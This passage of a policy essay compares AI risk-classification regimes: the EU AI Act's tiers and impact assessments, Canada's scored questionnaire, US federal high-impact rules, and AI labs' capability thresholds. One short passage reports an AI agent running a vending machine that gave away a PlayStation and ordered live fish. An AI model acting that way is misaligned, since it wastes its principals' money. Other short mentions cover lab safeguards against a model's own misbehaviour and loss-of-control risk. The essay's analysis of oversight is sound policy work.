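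Most other systems, such as spam filters, have no mandatory requirements specific to them. The one general duty, in Article 4, applies to every tier. It requires developers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the context of use and the people affected. The duty is weak because, since an amendment in 2026, companies do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding.

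General-purpose models have separate rules, based partly on capability, and a voluntary code of practice.

### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

Article 26 sets out the main duties of deployers. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must check that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents, which developers have their own duty to report under Article 73. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and deployers must generally tell people when such a system helps to make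 decisions about them.

Article 27 comes closer still to what the critics want. It requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe the process in which they will use the system, how long and how often they will use it, who it is likely to affect and how it could harm them. They must also describe who will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify the national authority that enforces the Act.

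The three city councils in the earlier parking permit example would all be in the high-risk tier, assuming that a disabled parking permit counts as an essential public benefit, but their impact assessments would differ. The careful council could describe its reviewers and its appeal procedure, while the council with neither would have little to report. Article 27 sets no minimum standard for appeals, and the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment before a council goes ahead. A deployer can also reuse an earlier assessment in a similar case. It has to update the assessment if it considers that something has changed, so an organisation whose procedures have weakened would decide for itself whether an update is needed.

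Most private companies are exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't cover AI systems used in critical infrastructure, or systems that are high-risk only through the product route. For example, a supermarket chain can use AI to screen 50,000 job applicants without this assessment, and a public hospital can use AI in a surgical robot without one.

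For those who do need an assessment, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) provides a method with questionnaires and a worked case. The note is unofficial advice for EU-funded researchers, so a council would have to adapt it. Mantelero distinguishes between whether a system respects people's legal rights and whether it fits the values of the groups where it will operate. To judge whether it fits those values, an assessor needs to know about the particular place.

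The duties in Articles 26 and 27 apply only to systems classified as high-risk. For systems in lower tiers, the Act doesn't require anyone to examine how the deployer handles mistakes.

### One recruitment tool under different procedures

Suppose a company develops a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants by their predicted job performance. Ranking applicants is not a banned practice, and the tool is not part of a regulated product. But Annex III covers recruitment, so the tool is high-risk unless the exemption applies. It doesn't, because predicting someone's performance at work is profiling. The developer can work this out before it has any customers.

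A retailer buys the tool. At first a recruiter reads every application, including those the tool ranks lowest, and a rejected applicant can ask a second recruiter to review the decision. A year later the retailer cuts its recruitment team. The tool now rejects the bottom 80% of applicants automatically, and nobody answers requests for review.

The tool stays in the same tier, and neither the developer's duties nor the retailer's duties under Article 26 change. However, the retailer may now be breaching one of its duties if no competent person has the authority to oversee the system. Article 26 doesn't require a human review of each decision or an internal appeal. Applicants have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and they can complain to the authority, but neither right obliges the retailer to reconsider an application.

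The biggest legal change comes from a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Where an exception permits such a decision, the person can usually demand human involvement and contest the result. The retailer could not necessarily avoid this by having a manager approve the list without reading it. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others draw strongly on it.

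| Change to the example | Tier | Effect on duties |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer removes the recruiter's review | Still high-risk | Same AI Act duties, which the retailer may now be breaching; GDPR limits on automated decisions may apply |
| Retailer abolishes its internal appeal | Still high-risk | No change under the AI Act |
| A city council uses the tool instead of a retailer | Still high-risk | The council must register its use and carry out an impact assessment |
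| Developer sells a tool that only organises CVs for searching | Normally not high-risk | Developer documents its reasoning and registers the tool; Articles 26 and 27 don't apply |

Improving the retailer's procedures wouldn't lower the tier either. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the draft guidelines treat a recruitment system as potentially high-risk even if it only supports a human recruiter.

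The tool that only organises CVs is more troubling. The draft guidelines give this type of system as an example that can use the exemption. But if an overworked recruiter searches for "warehouse experience" and opens only the first ten results, the search order becomes a shortlist. Applicants further down are as badly off as they would be under the ranking tool, but without the protections of the high-risk tier. The employer could take on the developer's duties if it changed the tool's intended purpose to ranking, but it might never make that decision, because the recruiter just got into the habit of using the tool this way.

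### How well the categories sort real systems

A list of categories saves work only if people can tell which category a system belongs to. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a German study, tested this early on with 106 AI systems in companies. It placed 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low-risk tier, but could not clearly classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Much of the uncertainty concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used competing drafts of a law that negotiators were still changing.

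The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* is a much larger study based on the final Act. Its researchers collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 German start-ups, classified them with the help of a language model, and had people review the results. They gave each start-up the tier of its riskiest use. Of the 559 start-ups they could classify, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had transparency duties and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. None had a prohibited use.

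The researchers could not classify the remaining 69 start-ups (11%). Some descriptions were incomplete, and in other cases the tier depended on technical details or the context of deployment, which websites don't show. The unclassified share was much higher in the earlier study, at 40%, but the two samples are too different to show how much the Act's final text helped.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe concludes that high-risk systems are more common among German start-ups than the Commission expected, but its study's main result doesn't show that the Commission was wrong. In 2021 the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The study instead classified each company by its riskiest application, and the average start-up had about four applications. If each application had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about 25% of companies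 with four would have at least one that was high-risk. A company's products usually resemble one another, so the rate needed to reach 25% is probably higher than 7%.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not*, built an online tool that uses a series of questions to help people classify AI systems under the Act. They watched 11 employees apply it to their own AI projects, then had another 67 use it alone. Of these 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the product route, which requires a user to know whether any of 20 pieces of EU legislation applies and whether it demands an independent assessment. Users also had trouble with the term "safety component", partly because machinery law defines it differently.

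Some participants answered incorrectly in the section on banned practices because they considered how someone might misuse the system, when the question was about intended use. Considering misuse is roughly what critics of category lists recommend. Other participants couldn't say exactly what their system was for because it was unfinished or had many functions.

All 78 participants worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees, and the study doesn't provide an overall error rate, so it is better evidence of where people get stuck than of how often they choose the wrong tier. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples, since participants consulted examples more than any other help. The Commission's draft guidelines now contain more than 130 pages of examples, which should help people classify ordinary products.

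AI agents, which pursue goals by taking many actions with little supervision, are harder to classify by purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) criticizes the Act for assuming that a system can be defined at deployment and that its risk will stay fairly stable afterwards. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are not necessarily high-risk.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that Anthropic built on its model Claude to run an office vending machine. After improvements, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices than in an earlier trial. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. An EU assessor would probably have classified neither deployment as high-risk, and the losses were too small to make that classification wrong. The case still fits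 the critics' claim that one system can perform very differently in two places, but it doesn't establish why the results differed.

### Comparing the tiers with recorded harm

MIT's AI Incident Tracker, which analyses reports from the public AI Incident Database, assigns 5% of reported incidents to the Act's prohibited tier and 26% to its high-risk tier. The remaining 69% would therefore fall outside the two strictest tiers. If the tiers reflect danger, most harmful incidents might be expected to fall within those two.

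This is weak evidence that the tiers are wrong. A language model sorts the incidents and makes some errors, although MIT reports that it agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. The public and subject specialists submit the incidents voluntarily, so the database over-represents harm that people notice. People can see a fake video of a politician, but a job applicant rejected by software may never find out that software was involved.

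Many of the incidents are also crimes. About half were intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. The largest group of incidents involved malicious actors, and the vast majority of these concerned fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Fraudsters won't prepare the technical documentation required for high-risk systems, so the best response to these incidents may be policing, or requiring developers to block misuse, instead of a higher risk tier.

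The figures are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of systems each tier contains. If 10% of systems are high-risk and they account for 26% of incidents, they produce about three times as many incidents per system as the others on average, which would support the Act's classification. If a quarter of systems are high-risk, they produce incidents at about the same rate as the rest. Counting incidents also ignores their size, since a benefits scandal affecting 26,000 families and a single fake video can each be one entry.

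The tracker gives a reason not to treat "not high-risk" as "harmless". It can't show whether the high-risk duties prevent harm, because those duties haven't taken effect yet.

### Why lawmakers fix the categories in advance

The best argument for fixed tiers is that they give developers certainty early. If the recruitment tool's tier depended on each customer's appeal procedure, a low-risk product could become high-risk because a retailer had dismissed two recruiters. The developer could not then document training data it had already discarded. The evidence from appliedAI and from Schnitzer and colleagues shows that the Act gives developers less certainty than fixed tiers are supposed to give.

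Cost is another reason to be selective. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites an estimate prepared for the Commission that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. A start-up could hardly afford this for a low-risk tool such as one that suggests recipes. Some lawyers think the burden is excessive even for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act for overregulating them and calls the changes legislators made in 2026 "more cosmetic than real".

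The tiers also involve political choices that testing cannot settle. Gasiola and colleagues interpret them as the result of two balancing exercises, in which legislators first weighed the possible harm to people's rights against the legitimate purposes of using the system, and then weighed the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. Science cannot determine how many unfair loan refusals are as bad as one unfair school rejection. An elected parliament has a better claim to decide this than the company selling the software. The self-assessment in Article 6(3) is in tension with this argument because it gives part of the decision back to the company.

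Gasiola and colleagues also argue that the Act puts severity ahead of probability when it combines the two. This helps explain why a category can be useful even when deployments vary. Losing a job opportunity is serious whoever runs the recruitment software, so the category is a reasonable guide to how bad an error would be. The employer's procedures have more influence on how many errors go uncorrected, which the parking permit formula includes as the share of errors not caught. A tier based on intended purpose contains almost no information about that share.

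### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

The duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment, now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for the product route begin on 2 August 2028. AI in machinery has mostly moved to the separate machinery rules, which the Commission must extend to cover it by that date. The duties were delayed mainly because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards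 bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

A grace period extends the delay for some products. If a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool that first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore reach hundreds of new private employers in later years. The grace period would continue even though some of these employers might have no reviewers or appeals, because only a significant change to the software's design would end it.

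The Omnibus also added the ninth ban, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The best-known examples are "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. Legislators added the ban after these apps had spread, which they said had created an urgent need for it. It took effect on 2 December 2026, two years and four months after the Act entered into force. Adding a ban requires the Parliament and the member states to change the law. The Commission can add high-risk uses more quickly under Article 7, without new legislation, but only within the areas already in Annex III, according to the text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

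The new ban covers systems whose developers intend them to make such images. It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them. Those safeguards include correcting misuse that the developer observes or that other people report. Two equally capable image generators sold for the same purpose could therefore have different legal statuses because only one developer filters requests and acts on complaints.

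For deployers, the ban still depends on purpose. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator for advertisements breaks no rule, even if the generator accidentally produces a forbidden image. The developer must fix the generator, but only through measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. For example, a developer that runs its model as an online service can block an abusive user the same day, which is impossible if it has published the model's weights.

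## Scoring questionnaires and required safeguards: Canada and the United States

A government department that uses AI to make decisions about the public is a deployer, so it knows its own staff, reviews and appeals far better than an outside developer could. Governments' rules for their own use of AI therefore help show how much an assessment can account for institutional safeguards. Canada scores each system with a questionnaire and reduces the score slightly if the safeguards are good enough. The US government identifies high-impact uses and requires the same safeguards for all of them.

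### How Canada scores a system

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before an automated decision system goes into operation. The directive comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the rest of the government. It covers systems that assist an officer as well as those that decide alone, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

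The assessment is an online questionnaire, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. Answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Questions about the data the system uses carry the most points (55), followed by questions about the system's effects on people's rights, health and finances, including how long those effects last and whether they are reversible (52). The remaining questions cover the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

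Another 41 questions produce a mitigation score of at most 77 points. They cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to challenge a decision. The two scores combine as follows:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more of its maximum, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.

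The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor its outcomes and offer a way to challenge decisions. Other duties depend on the level, including these two:

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | Not required | System may decide alone |
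| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Required | System may decide alone |
| III (high) | 51–75% | Required | A person must decide |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Required | A person must decide |

### One benefits system, scored twice

Suppose a department drafts two versions of a plan for a system to assess housing allowance applications, and its answers to the risk questions are the same in both, totalling 95 points. In the first version, the department has consulted hardly anyone and has only a basic complaints form. In the second, it has tested its data for bias, keeps full records and runs a proper appeal process.

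| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Raw impact score | 95 of 169 | 95 of 169 |
| Mitigation score | 30 of 77 (39%) | 65 of 77 (84%) |
| Deduction | None | 14.25 |
| Current score | 95 (56%) | 80.75 (48%) |
| Level | III | II |

The strong safeguards lower the system by one level only because 95 points is close to a boundary. With a raw score of 110, the system would be at Level III with either set of safeguards. The deduction can change the level only if the raw score is just over 25%, between 50% and 59%, or between 75% and 88%, which together make up about a quarter of the scale.

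The deduction is also all or nothing. A department needs 62 mitigation points to get it, so one with 61 gets no deduction, the same as one with none. A department can miss 15 points and still qualify, and the formula doesn't distinguish points lost on consultation from points lost on appeals.

Canada's deduction gives institutional safeguards much less weight than the critics think they deserve. In the parking permit example, staff review and a working appeal reduced the expected harm by 85% compared with having neither, whereas Canada deducts at most 15%. The comparison is rough, because impact points don't measure harm in euros. There is also a good reason to keep the deduction small, which is that a larger one would give departments more credit for untested safeguards. Departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the safeguards are only plans, and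 again before launch, when nobody has yet used them on a real applicant.

Oddly, the department's good safeguards bring the housing system down to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The department must update its assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. Removing the officer would probably count as such a change, but cutting the officer's time per file from twenty minutes to two might not.

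Not knowing the answers to risk questions can lower a system's level as much as good safeguards can. The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it can understate the risk. If the department with weak safeguards didn't know the answers to risk questions worth 12 of its 95 points, its raw score would fall to 83, or 49%, and the system would be at Level II.

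The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a system that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was too low for the deduction, but the deduction would not have changed the system's level. It was already at Level I, the lowest, which requires no peer review or special notice to the public.

### Who checks the Canadian answers

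The Secretariat advises departments to complete the questionnaire with a team that has expertise in each subject it covers. Privacy officials should review the assessment before publication. The Secretariat's chief information officer oversees compliance with the directive, and the officer's staff help departments interpret the questions. Departments must be ready to produce evidence for their answers "upon request", a much weaker requirement than having to submit it.

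Peer review provides another check from Level II upwards, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* leaves the choice of reviewers to the department. A department that underestimates its risks and arrives at Level I doesn't need a reviewer, so peer review may miss the systems whose scores most need checking.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an online form, displays the score, and departments may use it as many times as they like. This helps a project team see early which design choices raise the risk. It would also help a team that scores 51%, just above the cutoff for a higher impact level, find an answer it could change to get below the cutoff.

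People outside the project teams have noticed these weaknesses. In a consultation for its third review of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recorded requests for stronger oversight, a public register of systems, and better assessments that are easier to find. The staff responsible for the questionnaire call it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). Publishing the assessments does let outsiders read and dispute a department's answers.

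### What the US government requires

The US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. OMB set them out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that replaced a similar one from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) found that the Trump administration gave less priority to bias and equity but kept most of the structure, including the rule that an agency must adopt the minimum safeguards or stop using the system. The two texts do have a lot in common, though Friedler helped write the earlier memorandum and so is not a neutral judge of its influence.

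US federal agencies must list their AI use cases every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which gives the instructions for the list, defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" for an agency's work, as did OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024). A use case defined this way is much closer to a single deployment than the EU's "recruitment" or "credit scoring" is. An agency can still make one entry for a common tool, such as an email sorter, that dozens of its offices use, but it must report any high-impact use individually.

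A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact when the output is such a basis. These categories include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, screening applicants for federal jobs, deciding who can receive important benefits, and detecting fraud against government services. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must explain the decision in writing, and the agency must publish a summary.

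A high-impact use requires seven practices:

- testing before deployment, under conditions that reflect expected real-world outcomes
- an impact assessment
- monitoring for harm and for changes in the system or its context
- training for the people who operate the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- a way for users and the public to give feedback

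The impact assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on people's rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. If a use doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop it. NIST's framework recommends most of these steps but is voluntary.

The memorandum exempts small, temporary pilots if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must tell OMB within 30 days and renew the waiver every year. Phrases such as "where appropriate" give agencies further discretion. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses a benefit can't use it to demand an appeal.

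### Which uses count as high-impact

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025. GovExec (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 105%, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, using a higher total for 2024. Part of the increase came from changes in reporting. NASA's count, for example, rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research and development.

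Brookings counts 445 high-impact uses, 12.3% of the total. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that another 110 belonged to a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the agencies decided that they were not. Many of those agencies said that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called this test "extremely narrow" in comments to FedScoop. Friedler said the test was hard to apply when a system informs a person who then decides, and that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

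Agencies also used the test to change earlier classifications. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 lists and found that 32 had lost their high-risk status, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department. In over half of the 32 cases, the agency again said that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained high-risk status. But most classifications did not change, and 85% of the uses that were high-risk in 2024 kept that status.

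In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Yet OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact, and the EU's draft guidelines are stricter about such tools.

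### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices for their high-impact uses or stop those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

Some agencies took seriously the threat of having to stop noncompliant uses. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other agency, filled in the compliance fields for the 90 it had deployed. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them.

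Other agencies' records were incomplete. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its list showed that monitoring was still under development and the independent review was unfinished. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its remaining high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had posted no updates.

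Other agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying systems. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management system was no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot. These may well have been sensible corrections, since an office assistant is rarely used to decide anyone's rights. But the lists don't give outsiders enough information to tell whether an agency reclassified a system to correct a mistake or to avoid obligations.

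Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had waived the tool's independent review, which wasn't required because the department had classified the tool as not high-impact. Agencies have little reason to request a waiver, which must be renewed annually and reported to OMB, if they can decide that a use is not high-impact.

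Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 lists lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A safeguard may exist even if its field is blank, and some agencies have since filled in theirs. Completed fields are also limited evidence, because agencies have to write an answer in only one of the nine compliance fields, the one about potential impacts. The others are mostly multiple choice, including the one on whether an "established appeal process" exists. In the parking permit example, the council whose appeal few people used could truthfully give the same answer as the careful council.

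### What the auditors found

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within the government, have examined some of the records behind the lists. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the tax inspector general looked at five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and found testing documents for only one. IRS officials said they had checked the data for all five but had not prioritized documenting the checks. For high-impact uses that were already running, the IRS also promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to stop any use that didn't comply.

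The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency was testing a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans but had left it off its list, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Managers said the model, which could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent, was not high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed. As a pilot, the model might have been exempt from the seven practices, but agencies are still supposed to list pilots. The agency had also not yet convened its AI governance board or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

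GAO, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in 2026 that OMB's instructions gave agencies too little direction on privacy, and that this made their use of AI more likely to expose sensitive data.

Even an agency with complete paperwork may not have the staff to carry out what it has promised. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called it "untenable" to keep a person involved in AI decisions after staff cuts. One official's remark doesn't establish how many reviews have stopped, but it identifies a cause of failure that an impact assessment written before the cuts would probably have missed.

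### A discount or a requirement

Canada and the United States would assess the housing allowance system differently. Canada's rules cover it even if an officer makes every decision, and the duties that apply depend on the system's level. In the United States, deciding who gets such a benefit would be presumed high-impact, so the agency would have to adopt all seven practices. It would not have to adopt any of them if it said that the officer's judgement was the principal basis for each decision.

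Canada's rules have requirements too, so the two countries differ partly in emphasis. But under Canada's mitigation score, a department can make up for a poor appeal process with good privacy measures. A family wrongly refused a housing allowance gains nothing from well-protected data if nobody will review its case. The US approach of requiring each safeguard separately handles this better, and the duty to stop gives the requirement some force. Veterans Affairs withdrew four of its systems, which it might not have done for the 15% deduction that Canada offers.

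The US approach is weaker on scope. Because the practices apply in full or not at all, an agency can avoid a lot of work by deciding that a use is not high-impact. Officials also often rely too heavily on recommendations that are formally only advice. Canada's rule, which covers any system that assists an officer, is harder to avoid. Combining Canada's scope with the US requirements would probably be better than either approach alone, although it would cover many more systems and cost more to run.

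### The weakness of self-assessment

Both governments let the organisation that wants the system judge its risks. A Canadian department answers its own questionnaire and selects its own peer reviewers. A US agency decides whether its use is high-impact, and the independent reviewer works for the same agency. Managers under pressure to clear a backlog have an interest in a low score, and even honest managers may miss flaws in a procedure they designed. The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment has the same weakness. FedScoop (2025) compared US agencies' compliance plans and found that they follow different steps to decide what is high-impact.

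Vague answers make outside scrutiny harder. In FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the Justice Department's descriptions made it extremely difficult to tell how good its systems were or who was auditing them.

Defenders of self-assessment can argue that it at least records who is responsible. The Canadian questionnaire has a field for the name of the senior official in charge of the programme, and a US agency must get the signature of the person who accepts the risk. If the system later harms people, that official can't easily claim that nobody in particular made the decision. The records are less useful to the public in the United States, where an agency can replace the contact address in its published list with a general one.

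Written duties also give auditors something to check. The tax inspector general could report that four of five IRS uses had no testing documents because there was a rule to judge them against. The fraud model at the Small Business Administration shows the limit of this defence, since a system missing from an agency's list has no signed assessment to examine. The inspector general found that model anyway, but most agencies' lists have had no such audit, and an auditor who reads only the list will miss whatever the agency left out.

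## What AI laboratories assess: model capabilities and prohibited uses

Companies that build leading AI models, often called AI laboratories, may release a model to hundreds of millions of people and rarely know what any one of them will do with it. So they can't assess deployments the way a government department can assess its own. Instead, they rely mainly on testing models for dangerous capabilities and publishing lists of prohibited uses.

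### From a severe harm to a threshold

Most leading laboratories have a policy based on capability thresholds, with a name such as "responsible scaling policy" or "frontier safety framework". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, lists what these policies share, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for testing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a useful example because OpenAI has since had to apply its strictest level. The framework begins with a definition of severe harm, which is "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI then tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

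- It is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a way for AI to bring about the harm.
- It is measurable with tests.
- It is severe by the definition above.
- It is new, in that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- It is immediate or impossible to remedy.

Three kinds of capability met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself.

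These criteria exclude most of the harms discussed so far. A wrongly refused parking permit is not severe in this sense, officials were wrongly refusing permits long before 2021, and a working appeal can correct the mistake. Even the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would probably not meet them. Thresholds are meant for harms that a second reviewer or an appeal could do little about, so a laboratory that uses them can still accept that these safeguards matter for other harms.

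Each tracked capability has two thresholds, High and Critical. For cybersecurity they work roughly as follows:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI commits to |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use by staff |
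| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would be good enough |

A model crosses the High threshold for biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful uplift in creating a known biological or chemical threat, meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 provided.

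### Testing the model and deciding on safeguards

OpenAI tries to measure the most that an attacker could do with a model. Its testers use the strongest settings and the best supporting software, with a version of the model that almost never refuses a request. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the testers should also retrain the model, as an attacker with a copy could. OpenAI still treats the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users may later find better ways to use the same model.

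OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model. If the results are unclear, it can add slower studies, such as laboratory work or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, match each with a safeguard, and decide how to measure whether the safeguard works. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

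The framework therefore covers the conditions of release as well as the model itself. OpenAI must reassess a model if it changes those conditions, for example by letting customers retrain it, and can restrict a model to users it trusts. But these are conditions that OpenAI controls, such as who gets access and which filters run. OpenAI calls a release a "deployment", whereas the critics use the word for what happens afterwards in a particular hospital or council, and the framework does not examine the staff there.

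One clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The clause is understandable, since one company's restraint achieves less once another has released the same capability. But it also lets the least careful developer influence how careful the others have to be.

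### The first model at the Critical level

OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company paused work on Astra, put its largest training run on hold and stopped some other training for about two weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, the first to do so, and set out stronger safeguards for its release. Astra is now on the market.

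The threshold led OpenAI to stop and add protection despite strong commercial reasons to continue. It worked less well as an advance plan. In 2025 OpenAI had left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified, expecting to update the framework before any model reached that level. It announced the update only when it had evidence that Astra might already have reached it. OpenAI then had to decide what protection was sufficient while an expensive model was waiting for release, the kind of pressure that advance commitments are supposed to avoid.

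### The EU code of practice

Frameworks like OpenAI's began as voluntary promises, but they now have a legal role. The EU AI Act imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management. The code is voluntary, so a developer may try to prove compliance another way.

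OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, is the company's public summary of its framework under the code and also the document that California's law on advanced AI requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

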